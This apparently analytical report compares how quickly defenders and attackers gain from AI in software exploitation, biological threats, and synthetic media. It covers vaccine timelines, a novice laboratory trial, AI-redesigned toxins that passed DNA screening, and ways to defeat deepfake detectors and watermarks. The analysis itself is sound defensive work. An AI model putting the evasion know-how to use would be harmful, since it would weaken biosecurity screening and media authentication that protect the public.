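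In software exploitation, defenders had the best models first. Google announced in November 2024 that its AI had found a new flaw in SQLite, and the first zero-day that Google attributed to criminals using AI came to light in May 2026. This apparent head start of 18 months is an upper estimate, since criminals may have done the same thing earlier unnoticed. The two feats also weren't equal, because the criminals' exploit was useful only to someone who already had a password.

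The 18-month lead was Google's, though, not that of defenders in general. Most Glasswing partners got Mythos only a month before the criminals' zero-day became public. A hospital that first used AI to search its own code in October 2026 would be five months behind attackers by the same measure.

Finding new flaws first also helps little against the attacks that Hultquist says are most common, which exploit flaws that already have a fix. Attackers and defenders both start working on those flaws when the patch comes out.

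## Biological threats and the time it takes to field a countermeasure

Medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests used against biological threats) take much longer to field than software patches because they require testing and manufacturing. The first COVID-19 vaccine backed by a large trial received authorisation 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, a record for speed.

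Defenders also start later. A company can search its own code before anyone attacks it, but nobody can tailor a vaccine to a new virus without its genetic sequence, which usually comes from people who are already ill. Harm therefore begins before work on that kind of vaccine does, so d ≤ h + a can't hold. We can split d into p, the work people can do before they know the pathogen, and r, the work that starts once they recognise it. A head start in AI can help defenders finish p before an attack. The outbreak grows throughout r, so preparing mostly means moving work from r to p.

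### How long the COVID-19 vaccines took

Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health together developed one of the two fastest COVID-19 vaccines. Most of the dates below come from *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), by CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, and from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timeline* (2021). The design date comes from a scientific review, *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

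| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 2 | 13 January | Moderna and the government scientists finish the vaccine's design |
| 42 | 22 February | Moderna produces the first batches |
| 65 | 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| 139 | 29 May | The second-stage trial begins |
| 198 | 27 July | The large third-stage trial begins |
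| 324 | 30 November | Moderna applies for US emergency authorisation |
| 342 | 18 December | The US regulator, the FDA, authorises the vaccine |
| 386 | 31 January 2021 | People worldwide have received 100 million doses of all COVID-19 vaccines |
| 469 | 24 April 2021 | The total reaches 1 billion doses |

Design took two of the 342 days, so instant design would have shortened the time to authorisation by 0.6%. Everything before the first volunteer, including design and manufacture of the first batches, took 65 days, and the FDA's review took 18. Testing the vaccine in people took the other 259 days, about three quarters of the total.

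Getting a vaccine even two days sooner is worthwhile in a pandemic. According to CEPI's *What will it take?*, the world had recorded just over 2 million cases by day 100 and almost 70 million by December 2020, so cases doubled every 44 days on average. At that rate, about 3% fewer cases will have occurred when a vaccine arrives if it arrives two days sooner. In December 2020, that was about 2 million cases.

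The two-day design time also understates what AI could contribute, because research on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already shown Moderna's designers which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* lists such earlier discoveries among the main reasons for the speed of vaccine development in 2020. For a virus from a family that nobody had studied, design might take months or years, and AI could save a much larger share of the total time.

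### Which stages AI can shorten

| Stage | What sets the pace | Where AI can help |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Samples, sequencing and officials' willingness to report | Spotting unusual patterns, comparing genomes |
| Design | Knowledge of related pathogens | Most of the work |
| Test in animals | Animal biology | Choosing candidates, predicting some side effects |
| Test in people | Immune responses, the infection rate, volunteers' consent | Choosing trial sites, checking data |
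| Authorise | How much evidence regulators want | Preparing and reviewing documents |
| Manufacture | Factories, raw materials and quality tests | Adjusting the production process |
| Distribute | Transport, cold storage, staff and public trust | Planning deliveries |

Biology sets a minimum time for human trials. A full immune response takes 14 to 21 days to appear. If a vaccine needs two doses 28 days apart, researchers can't measure its full effect on a volunteer until six or seven weeks after the first injection. CEPI hopes scientists will find earlier signs in the blood that predict protection, but it wrote in 2022 that gaps in immunology were holding this work back more than gaps in computing.

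Large vaccine trials have to wait for participants to catch the disease. In 2020 the FDA told developers to enrol at least 30,000 people and wanted vaccines to be at least 50% effective, according to *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022). Suppose half of the 30,000 receive a vaccine that halves their risk, and the researchers need 150 infections to be confident of the result. If 0.2% of unvaccinated people fall ill each month, the trial records about 45 infections a month and finishes in a little over three months. If public health measures cut the infection rate to a tenth of that, the trial takes almost three years. Trials therefore finish fastest where the disease is spreading fastest, and AstraZeneca moved late-stage trials to South Africa and Brazil when cases in the Northern Hemisphere fell.

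AI probably helped the 2020 trials most by speeding up clerical work. Pfizer used it to check trial data as they came in, and had a final dataset 22 hours after the last entry. CEPI puts the usual time at three to six weeks, so Pfizer saved at least ten times as much time on this step as Moderna would have saved by designing its vaccine instantly. Changes in management saved even more time. CEPI estimates that developers cut the idle time between stages, such as waiting for committees to meet, from about 12 months to less than three weeks.

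### The 100-day plan

CEPI wants a vaccine to be ready for first authorisation and manufacture at scale within 100 days of a pandemic pathogen being recognised. The G7 and G20 endorsed this goal, the 100 Days Mission, in 2021. CEPI calculated that developing a vaccine would still take 250 to 300 days using the best practices of every developer from 2020. Its 100-day plan allows about five weeks to adapt an existing prototype vaccine and make the first doses, eight weeks to test it and one week to authorise it for the people at highest risk.

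The 100-day plan saves 150 days, about 70% of them by changing the standard of proof. The 250-day timetable includes about 15 weeks, or 105 days, for a large trial that counts infections. Under the 100-day plan, regulators would instead authorise the vaccine once volunteers showed a strong immune response, and researchers would measure how well it prevents disease while people were already using it. Better AI could make early authorisation safer by predicting protection more accurately, but regulators would still have to decide whether a disease was dangerous enough to justify it, and CEPI would reserve this route for very severe outbreaks.

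Most people are also not protected until well after a vaccine is authorised. After Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on day 326, the world took 60 days to give 100 million doses and 143 days to give a billion. At the same pace, a vaccine authorised on day 100 would reach a billion doses on day 243. This estimate is optimistic, because manufacturers in 2020 had several months to build up production before any regulator approved their vaccines. A billion doses of a two-dose vaccine is enough for only about 6% of the world's population.

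Progress towards the goal has been uneven. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that 100 days is "not yet achievable in many areas". It credits AI with improving vaccine design, disease surveillance and the search for new uses of old drugs. But it finds that funding for research on countermeasures fell again in the 2024 financial year, most steeply for drugs, and that nobody has thoroughly tested the arrangements for responding to an outbreak.

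### Rules that change the protection delay

Emergency authorisation lets people use a product before it has a full licence. For the first COVID-19 vaccines, filing and review took less than a month, compared with about 12 months for earlier vaccines. This was partly because regulators read results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file. Developers kept collecting safety data and applied for full licences later.

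China authorised a vaccine made by Sinopharm on day 193 and Russia authorised Sputnik V on day 213, both without results from a large trial. The Chinese decision came 133 days before Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine. CEPI writes that the early approvals caused no evident harm, but they were of limited use in other countries. The World Health Organization didn't list Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use until day 482, and it still hadn't listed Sputnik V in October 2022.

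Some diseases are too rare for a trial that counts infections and too deadly for researchers to infect volunteers on purpose. The FDA's Animal Rule, adopted in 2002, covers products for these diseases. It lets a developer use animal studies, usually in more than one species, to show that a product works, if scientists understand how the disease and the treatment work well enough to expect the same effect in people. The developer still has to test safety in human volunteers. The rule lets governments stockpile treatments for known threats before an attack, which moves nearly all of d into p.

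Animal evidence can mislead, though. In 2018 the FDA approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat based on its efficacy in animals. When researchers later tested it on patients with mpox, a related disease, it didn't make their sores heal faster. It might still work against smallpox, but nobody will know until there is an outbreak.

A 2022 US law lets the FDA designate a platform technology, which Morgan Lewis' *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Its New Platform Technology Designation Program* (2024) describes as a well-understood method that several drugs can share. The particles that carry a vaccine's genetic instructions into cells are a plausible example. Developers can draw on data from an earlier product that used the same platform, and the FDA's draft guidance of May 2024 explains how. This should reduce the laboratory and manufacturing evidence a new vaccine needs, but developers still have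 to test whether the vaccine produces a good immune response in people.

Prototype vaccines can save more time than these rules. Fewer than 30 families of viruses are known to cause disease in humans. Scientists could make a vaccine against one member of each dangerous family, test it, and adapt it when a related virus appears. *Preparing for the 100 days mission* (Bennett and Embry, 2025) recommends that developers take such vaccines as far as early human trials before any outbreak. CEPI thinks scientists with a good prototype could design the new vaccine in about two days.

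Faster design by AI seems most valuable here, since it could give developers better prototypes for pathogen families they know little about. But the prototypes would still have to wait for early trials. If each trial takes a year and funders can pay for five at a time, testing 25 prototypes takes five years, however quickly AI designs them.

The United States has cut some of this preparation. In 2025 the government closed a network of research centres for antiviral drugs and Project NextGen, which funded better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. That August, the health department announced that it was winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer had developed fastest. These cuts could easily lengthen d in the next pandemic by more than AI-designed vaccines shorten it.

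### What an attacker would need

A biological attack requires knowledge, materials, laboratory skill, and a way to produce enough of the agent and release it. Chatbots help most directly with knowledge. They can also help people work out why an experiment failed, but they can't supply controlled materials or practise a delicate procedure for somebody.

Suppose a group has a 30% chance of meeting each of the first four requirements, independently of the others, and so about a 0.8% chance of meeting all four. If AI raises only the chance of meeting the knowledge requirement, to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 2.4%. This triples the risk, which is serious, but nearly all such groups would still fail at one or more of the other three requirements. If AI also makes people better at laboratory work, the overall chance rises much further. Evidence about practical skill therefore matters more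 than evidence about how many facts a model can supply.

Attackers avoid many of the steps that delay defenders. They don't have to prove that their product is safe, wait for a regulator or deliver a dose to every person, and a contagious disease spreads without further work. But they have to work in secret, which makes it harder to buy supplies, hire skilled people or find out whether the weapon works. Their attack delay is therefore likely to be months or years, though there are too few cases to estimate it well.

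### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on practical skill comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the best AI models of the time. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks used a harmless virus to represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

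| Outcome | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |
| Got further, on average, through the steps of each task | Yes | No |

On the trial's main measure, AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. With only nine successes in total, the trial gave little evidence about whether AI helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

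The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than people without it, and their completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, which would raise a 20% chance to 28%. The plausible range for the multiplier was 0.74 to 2.6.

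Participants' behaviour helps explain the small effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show physical technique. The AI models often gave wrong answers on a task that required exact genetic sequences, and novices would have found these errors hard to notice. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have. Those who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

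The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants practised the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. But a determined group could work full time for longer than the trial's eight weeks. The most important limit now is the age of the models. No published trial of this kind seems to have tested the models of 2026.

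### Why developers' judgments sound more alarming

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the company's policy, describes a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon, and Anthropic reworded it in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now covers models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although the new threshold sounds harder to meet.

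In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same classification. It later released the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same biological safeguards as Opus 5, according to its *Transparency Hub*.

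These judgments can look inconsistent with a trial in which AI made no significant difference, partly because they concern models about a year newer and different users. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a model that does little for undergraduates could save a trained biologist weeks. CB-2 covers only expert-level work, which the trial didn't study.

The burden of proof also differs, because a scientist needs strong evidence to claim that AI helps, while a company deciding on safeguards needs only a real possibility that it does. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would do 1 unit of harm by blocking research and annoying customers, and missing safeguards would do 1,000 units of harm if the model is dangerous. Safeguards are then worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.1%. The trial came nowhere near ruling out a chance that high, even for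 the models of 2025. A CB-1 classification is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic thinks it can't rule out than of what novices can do.

Outsiders can't fully check the CB-2 verdicts. MCNAIR researchers reviewed the evidence for a later model, Mythos 5.1, and MCNAIR points out that Anthropic relies heavily on tests run by people. The last new automated CB-2 test the researchers knew of dated from May 2026. Human-run tests may be more realistic, but they are slow and hard for others to repeat, while new models appear every few weeks.

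Governments can stockpile vaccines and drugs for known agents, so all of d can pass before an attack. For a new agent, they have to rely on prototype vaccines and on defences that work against any pathogen. If models cross CB-2, stockpiles will protect people from a smaller share of threats.

### Screening DNA orders, and fixing the screen

Laboratories commonly order custom DNA from companies that make it. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls synthesis a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material. Screening hinders or stops attackers before anyone is ill.

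DNA companies use software to screen for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI protein-design tools can produce a sequence that looks different and may still do the same thing. In October 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington used AI to write alternative sequences for a known toxin. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that nearly all of them passed the screening at four DNA companies. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, who was at the workshop, advised them not to distribute their paper.

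The team spent the next two years working with the four companies to test the screening methods and develop patches, according to Horvitz in *The Paraphrase Project*. It published its findings on 2 October 2025, after the companies had updated their software, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). Thousands of altered sequences had passed the old software. In a second test, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous ones, according to Donlon, a trade journalist.

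The 3% is hard to interpret. The sequences were computer predictions, and the team doesn't know whether the proteins would work, so the real danger could be much smaller than the figure suggests. An attacker also can't retry as easily as a hacker can, because each suspicious order gives the company a name and an address. If every refused order leads to an investigation, an attacker who keeps trying until caught has only a 3% chance of success, but that chance grows with each attempt if companies refuse orders without telling anybody. Reporting suspicious orders could therefore matter as much as catching the last 3%.

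Private disclosure succeeded in this case, with advantages that software projects often lack. Only a few organisations needed the patch, and they could install it on their own systems, so it took effect almost as soon as it was ready. By the time attackers could read the published paper, the participating companies had mostly closed the weakness it described. But the weakness was kept secret for two years, long enough that another group could have discovered it with widely available design tools. The patches also don't protect the customers of companies that never installed them.

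Another gap is that some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site, so no outside company sees the order. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that a 2023 US executive order encouraged makers of these machines to screen their customers. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, thinks the larger problem will be predicting which entirely new proteins are dangerous. Software can recognise a disguised version of a known toxin by comparing it with the original, but there is no original to compare an entirely new toxin with.

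### Defences that don't depend on the pathogen

If screening fails, the next way to save time is to detect the outbreak sooner. People infected with many viruses shed genetic material into sewers, often before they see a doctor. Laboratories already test wastewater for known viruses. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also detect viruses nobody was looking for. Suppose doctors would recognise a new disease once 10,000 people had caught it, and sewage monitoring would detect it at 1,000, which is 3.3 doublings earlier. If cases double every week, that brings r forward by about 23 days, more than eleven times as long as Moderna could have saved on design.

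AI should be useful for detecting biological threats, since the work involves picking a few unusual genetic sequences out of an enormous number of ordinary ones. But it will have the same problem with false alarms that network defenders have. A system that checks 1,000 samples a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000 will raise about one false alarm a day, and officials may stop paying attention. Someone also has to act on the warning, and three weeks' notice has little value if a government spends that time waiting for confirmation.

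Protective equipment works as soon as people put it on. Respirators that meet the American N95 standard must filter at least 95% of test particles, although a poor fit lets in air around the edges. Governments can store reusable respirators for years and use them against a new disease without a new trial. The delay before people are protected is the time it takes to hand them out. In early 2020 that delay was long because stocks were small and many countries wanted the same masks at once.

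Cleaner indoor air protects people even if they do nothing. In a room where ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, adding filters that clean it another four times an hour cuts the steady level of airborne virus to about a third, if little virus is lost in other ways. Suppose each infected person infects two others, with five days between generations of infection. If half of those infections happen in rooms that could have such filters, and the filters cut infections there by two thirds, each person infects 1.33 others instead. Starting from ten cases, the generation that falls on day 100 would have about 3,000 new infections with the filters and about 10 million without them.

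Those figures are rough, since in a real outbreak people change their behaviour and become immune, and some diseases don't spread through the air. But they show why slowing an outbreak can be worth more than speeding up a vaccine by a few weeks. Building owners have to pay for filters that benefit everybody, and fitting them in half of the relevant buildings takes years, so a government that waits until it recognises the pathogen will start too late.

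## Synthetic media, detection and proof of origin

Synthetic media are pictures, recordings and text that AI makes or substantially alters. They include deepfakes, which realistically show a real person doing or saying something they never did. Detectors look for traces that generators leave in their output, so developers usually need examples from a generator before their detectors can catch its output reliably. Watermarks and signed records instead attach information about a file's origin when somebody makes it. They can be in place before a new generator appears, but only if AI companies, camera makers and platforms use them.

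### How each defence works

Developers build a detector by collecting real and fake files, training a model to tell them apart and choosing a score above which a file counts as fake. The model might detect a seam where software pasted a generated face into a real frame, or faint patterns that the last stage of a generator leaves in the pixels.

A watermark is a hidden signal that the AI company itself adds. Google calls its version SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes an encoder that makes tiny changes to a finished picture and a decoder that later checks for them. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark the output of any image generator.

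Text can be watermarked through word choice, because a language model usually has several suitable words to choose from. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) explains that watermarking software uses a secret key to make the model favour some of them, and that a detector with the key can check whether those words appear too often. In a simplified version, the key marks half of all words as favoured at each step, and favoured words make up 50% of ordinary text and 60% of watermarked text. A watermarked essay of 1,000 words then has about 600 favoured words. Ordinary text of that length would have at least that many less than once in a billion times. A watermarked message of 50 words has about 30, but ordinary text would have at least that many about 10% of the time, so short messages are hard to identify.

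Rewriting also weakens the evidence. If a student replaces half the words in the essay, the count falls to about 550, and about one in 1,100 unmarked essays would reach that count by chance. Translating the text into another language and back removes the pattern almost completely, according to Infostart.

The main standard for signed records comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or program that supports the standard records what made the file and when, calculates a hash of the content, and signs the result with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later changes the content, its hash no longer matches the record. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed entry, so the file carries a history of those edits.

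| Defence | What a positive result supports | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The file resembles fakes the detector has learned to recognise | A new generator made it, or compression hid the traces |
| Watermark | A particular company's tool made or altered the file | Another tool made it, or editing destroyed the mark |
| Signed record | A known signer vouches for the file, and nobody has changed it since | Nobody signed it, or someone removed the record |

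A valid signature doesn't prove that the scene in a picture happened. EBU Spotlight (2026), a service of the European Broadcasting Union, found that SynthID's detector missed a photo of a screen showing an AI image from Google. According to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a marketing firm's blog post, Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo it takes. Someone who photographed that screen with a Pixel 10 would therefore have a validly signed photo of an AI image, possibly with no readable watermark.

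A missing label is better evidence that a file is real when platforms label more of the AI-made ones. Suppose a user sees equal numbers of real and AI-made videos. If the platform labels 67% of the AI-made ones, an unlabelled video has a 75% chance of being real (100 out of 133). If it labels 14%, the chance is 54%, barely above the 50% chance without labels. Where videos may be deceptive, both figures are too high, because people who want to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark.

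### Why detectors trail new generators

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed clearly that detectors are less accurate on unfamiliar fakes. It tested them on media in circulation: 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, mostly on social media or through a free checking service. The paper scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real file, so guessing gives 50%. Compared with the tests in the detectors' original papers, AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images.

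Training on fresh examples recovered much of the lost performance. After training on 60% of the collection, one audio detector's AUC rose from 43% to 91%, though image detectors improved little. The best commercial products reached 78% accuracy on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would reach at least 90%, but they base this on how often their own labellers agreed. The labellers could also search for an original recording or read a fact-check, while the software had only the file. The files were unusually hard to classify, because people had often submitted them when they couldn't tell whether they were real.

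Newer video generators caused the same problem. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 fakes from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. One leading detector, which had scored 94.3% on an earlier collection, scored 49.8% on this one. The best detector scored 69.7%. Some did worse than guessing on particular generators, rating the fakes as more genuine than the real clips.

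People did poorly too, though not quite as poorly as the study suggests. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips and recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real ones, which is about 64% accuracy on an even mix. Shykula and colleagues call the first figure near chance, but someone guessing would call real and fake clips fake equally often, and the volunteers called only 24% of the real clips fake.

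One generator animates still photos, and people couldn't tell its clips from real ones. They called 25.2% of its clips fake, about the same share as for real clips. Three detectors scored between 79.5% and 83.8% on the generator's clips, so software can still find traces that people can't see.

Training on recent fakes also helped here, but unpredictably. Retraining the best detector on clips from one open-weight generator raised its score on Google's Veo 3.1 from 76.6% to 95.6%, but retraining it on clips from another lowered its average score across all generators.

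In *TwinD*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the need for samples. They ran real frames through an autoencoder, a program that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, and then restored the real pixels in random patches. Many generators end with a similar rebuilding step, so a detector that learns its traces may recognise fakes from generators it wasn't trained on. They also blended altered copies of real frames into the originals, to train the detector to spot pasted faces. Trained on these pictures and an older set of fakes, TwinD scored 95.8% on the DF26 clips.

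That came 8 to 16 months after the release of the generators whose output TwinD detected. One training run takes about an hour on a single chip, so research accounted for most of this protection delay. The next delay could be much shorter if the method works on later generators. But two of TwinD's developers also helped make the DF26 collection, and nobody outside the team has yet tried hard to defeat the detector.

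Attackers who have access to a detector can use it to learn how to evade it. A developer can use the detector's score to train a generator until its output passes. Someone without those skills can crop, blur or compress a fake until the verdict changes. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which such simple edits defeated most open-source detectors. Adding music can defeat some audio detectors. Chandra and colleagues restricted access to their collection partly because deepfake makers could use it to learn how to avoid detection.

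### Screening a million uploads

When fakes are rare, detectors have the same false-alarm problem that network defenders have when attacks are rare. The best commercial image detector in the 2024 test found 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. These figures and its 82% accuracy imply that about 60% of the test images were fake and that the detector flagged about 1% of the real ones.

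Suppose a platform runs this detector on a million uploaded images, of which 1,000 are fake. The detector catches 710 fakes but also flags 9,990 real images, so 6.6% of its flags are correct. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged image, checking them all takes about 890 hours.

A higher score doesn't necessarily solve this. If TwinD's outputs for real and fake clips followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 95.8% would mean it caught only about 55% of fakes while flagging 1% of real clips. The platform would do better to screen fewer files. Suppose it screens only the 10,000 uploads spreading fastest, and 100 of those are fake. The image detector then flags 71 fakes and 99 real images, so 42% of its flags are correct and staff can review all 170 in about 14 hours.

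If 10% of all uploads are AI-made, 89% of the detector's flags are correct. But the flags are less useful, because most of those uploads may be harmless illustrations and the detector can't identify which ones people are passing off as real.

Watermarks produce far fewer false alarms if their makers set a strict threshold. A decoder that wrongly reads a mark in one unmarked file in a million would raise about one false alarm across the platform's million uploads. If 300 of the 1,000 fakes carried a readable mark, the platform could find those 300 with almost no review, but it would learn nothing about the other 700.

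### Where the record gets lost

A provenance label reaches a viewer only if several organisations create, preserve or display the record behind it. Suppose 90% of AI-made files start with a record, 80% of those keep it through editing, platforms preserve it on 80% of the remaining files, and they display a label for 80% of the files that still have it. Viewers would then see a label on 46% of AI-made files. Google's SynthID researchers write that metadata, which includes C2PA records, is often stripped by accident and trivial to remove on purpose.

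In May 2024 TikTok began reading C2PA records to label AI content made with other companies' tools (MacRumors, *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content*, 2024). In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms and found correct labels on only 169 (33%). TikTok had labelled only the videos made with its own tool.

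Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14% (15 of 105). Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but didn't seem to be adding the records to images from its own AI site. The system can work. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item from OpenAI's models, according to the news standards body IPTC (2026). But the test used tools from well-known companies that had promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people would be more likely to use an open-weight generator and leave out the mark.

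Public tools for reading the marks are also incomplete. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies and found them for six. Only one identified all the images from its own company's generator. Each tool generally reads only its own company's marks, so a journalist with a suspicious picture may have to try several. Even if none of them finds a mark, the picture may not be real. OpenAI has adopted SynthID, which may eventually reduce the number of systems, but Meta uses its own watermark. EBU Spotlight reports that in a Reuters test in July, Meta's tool missed some of the company's own AI images after they were cropped.

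### When the marking laws took effect

The EU and California both began to require machine-readable marks in August 2026. California's law, passed in 2024, was due to start on 1 January 2026, but legislators delayed it. The EU kept its planned August start but gave existing systems until 2 December 2026 to comply. An earlier proposal, which the law firm CMS described, would have given them until 2 February 2027.

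| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: new generative AI systems must mark their output. California: developers with over a million monthly users must mark images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool |
| 30 September 2026 | California removes the million-user threshold |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: systems already on the market before 2 August must also mark their output |
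| 1 January 2027 | California: large platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users |
| 1 January 2028 | California: makers of cameras and other recording devices get duties too |

The EU dates come from Lewis Silkin (2026), and the later California dates from TechInformed. Companies that break the EU rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Unlike California's rule, the EU rule also covers text. Under a voluntary EU code, material other than text should generally carry at least two machine-readable layers (Dagens PS, *2 december*, 2026). Using two layers makes sense because a watermark may survive when a platform strips the signed record.

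The common EU technical standards for marks and detectors aren't finished (凤凰网, *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026). More than 190 organisations have signed the code. But the EU rules mostly concern creating content, and only encourage platforms to keep the labels (RMIT, *The Repost*, 2026). California's duty on platforms may therefore help more with the problem that Indicator measured.

California changed its AI transparency law again eight weeks after it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that developers no longer have to offer users a visible label. Hidden marks must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as that is technically feasible. Developers must still provide a free tool for checking marks, but they may limit access to prevent misuse. This exception is sensible because an attacker could use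 an unrestricted tool to test ways of removing a mark, but journalists will find checking harder if developers apply it too broadly.

These laws came late for generators that people had already downloaded. Wan 2.2, one of the open-weight generators in the DF26 test, was released in July 2025, about a year before the EU duty began. A developer can add marks to new versions of such a model, but not to videos people make with old copies. Attackers could use these generators as soon as they were released, and defenders still depend on detectors or on signed records of real footage.

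### Elections, fraud and the liar's dividend

Many people expected deepfakes to disrupt the 2024 elections, but the visible damage was smaller than they feared. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute identified 27 AI-made items that went viral around that year's British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they had changed the results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections.

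Counts like Meta's miss fakes that nobody recognised, and it is hard to measure what changes a vote. The 2024 evidence also predates the video generators that fooled the DF26 volunteers. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan's argument doesn't depend much on how realistic a fake is. If people share a false story because it suits their politics, a crude edit or a wrong caption may work nearly as well as a perfect fake. Better video would then change less than the detection results suggest.

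Fraud is different, because a criminal needs to convince only one person, often in private, where nobody else can point out the fake. Dagens PS reports that fraudsters in Sweden used AI-made pictures of a well-known fund manager to cheat an investor out of 600,000 kronor. Another scam in 2026 used fake videos of the governor of the Bank of Italy, according to *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026). A label on a social network wouldn't help someone who receives such a video through a messaging app that strips records of its origin. Calling the supposed sender on a known number would help, however good the fake is.

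Fakes can also help a politician who has not used AI, because they make genuine evidence easier to dismiss. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at a Detroit airport. The crowd was real, and many people there had taken their own pictures.

The best experimental evidence on false claims of misinformation comes from surveys of more than 15,000 Americans by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation regained some support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly not when they had seen it on video. The video result is encouraging, but the surveys ran between 2020 and 2022, when people had more reason to trust video.

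Unreliable detectors can help liars dismiss real footage. If each of 20 public detectors wrongly flags 1% of real videos, independently of the others, there is an 18% chance that at least one will call a particular real video fake, and a politician who wants to deny the video needs to quote only that one. Signed records are better protection, because a news agency can use them to show that its footage is unchanged since the camera recorded it. But if viewers come to expect a signature, real footage without one will be easier to dismiss. Much of it will come from people with older phones, or from witnesses who removed the record because it could identify them.

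## The same persuasive ability used to debunk and to mislead

A language model can generate arguments that mislead people without any fake pictures, as well as arguments that talk people out of false beliefs. As with phishing, ordinary chatbots gave attackers and defenders this ability at about the same time. With h close to zero, a defence is in time only if d ≤ a.

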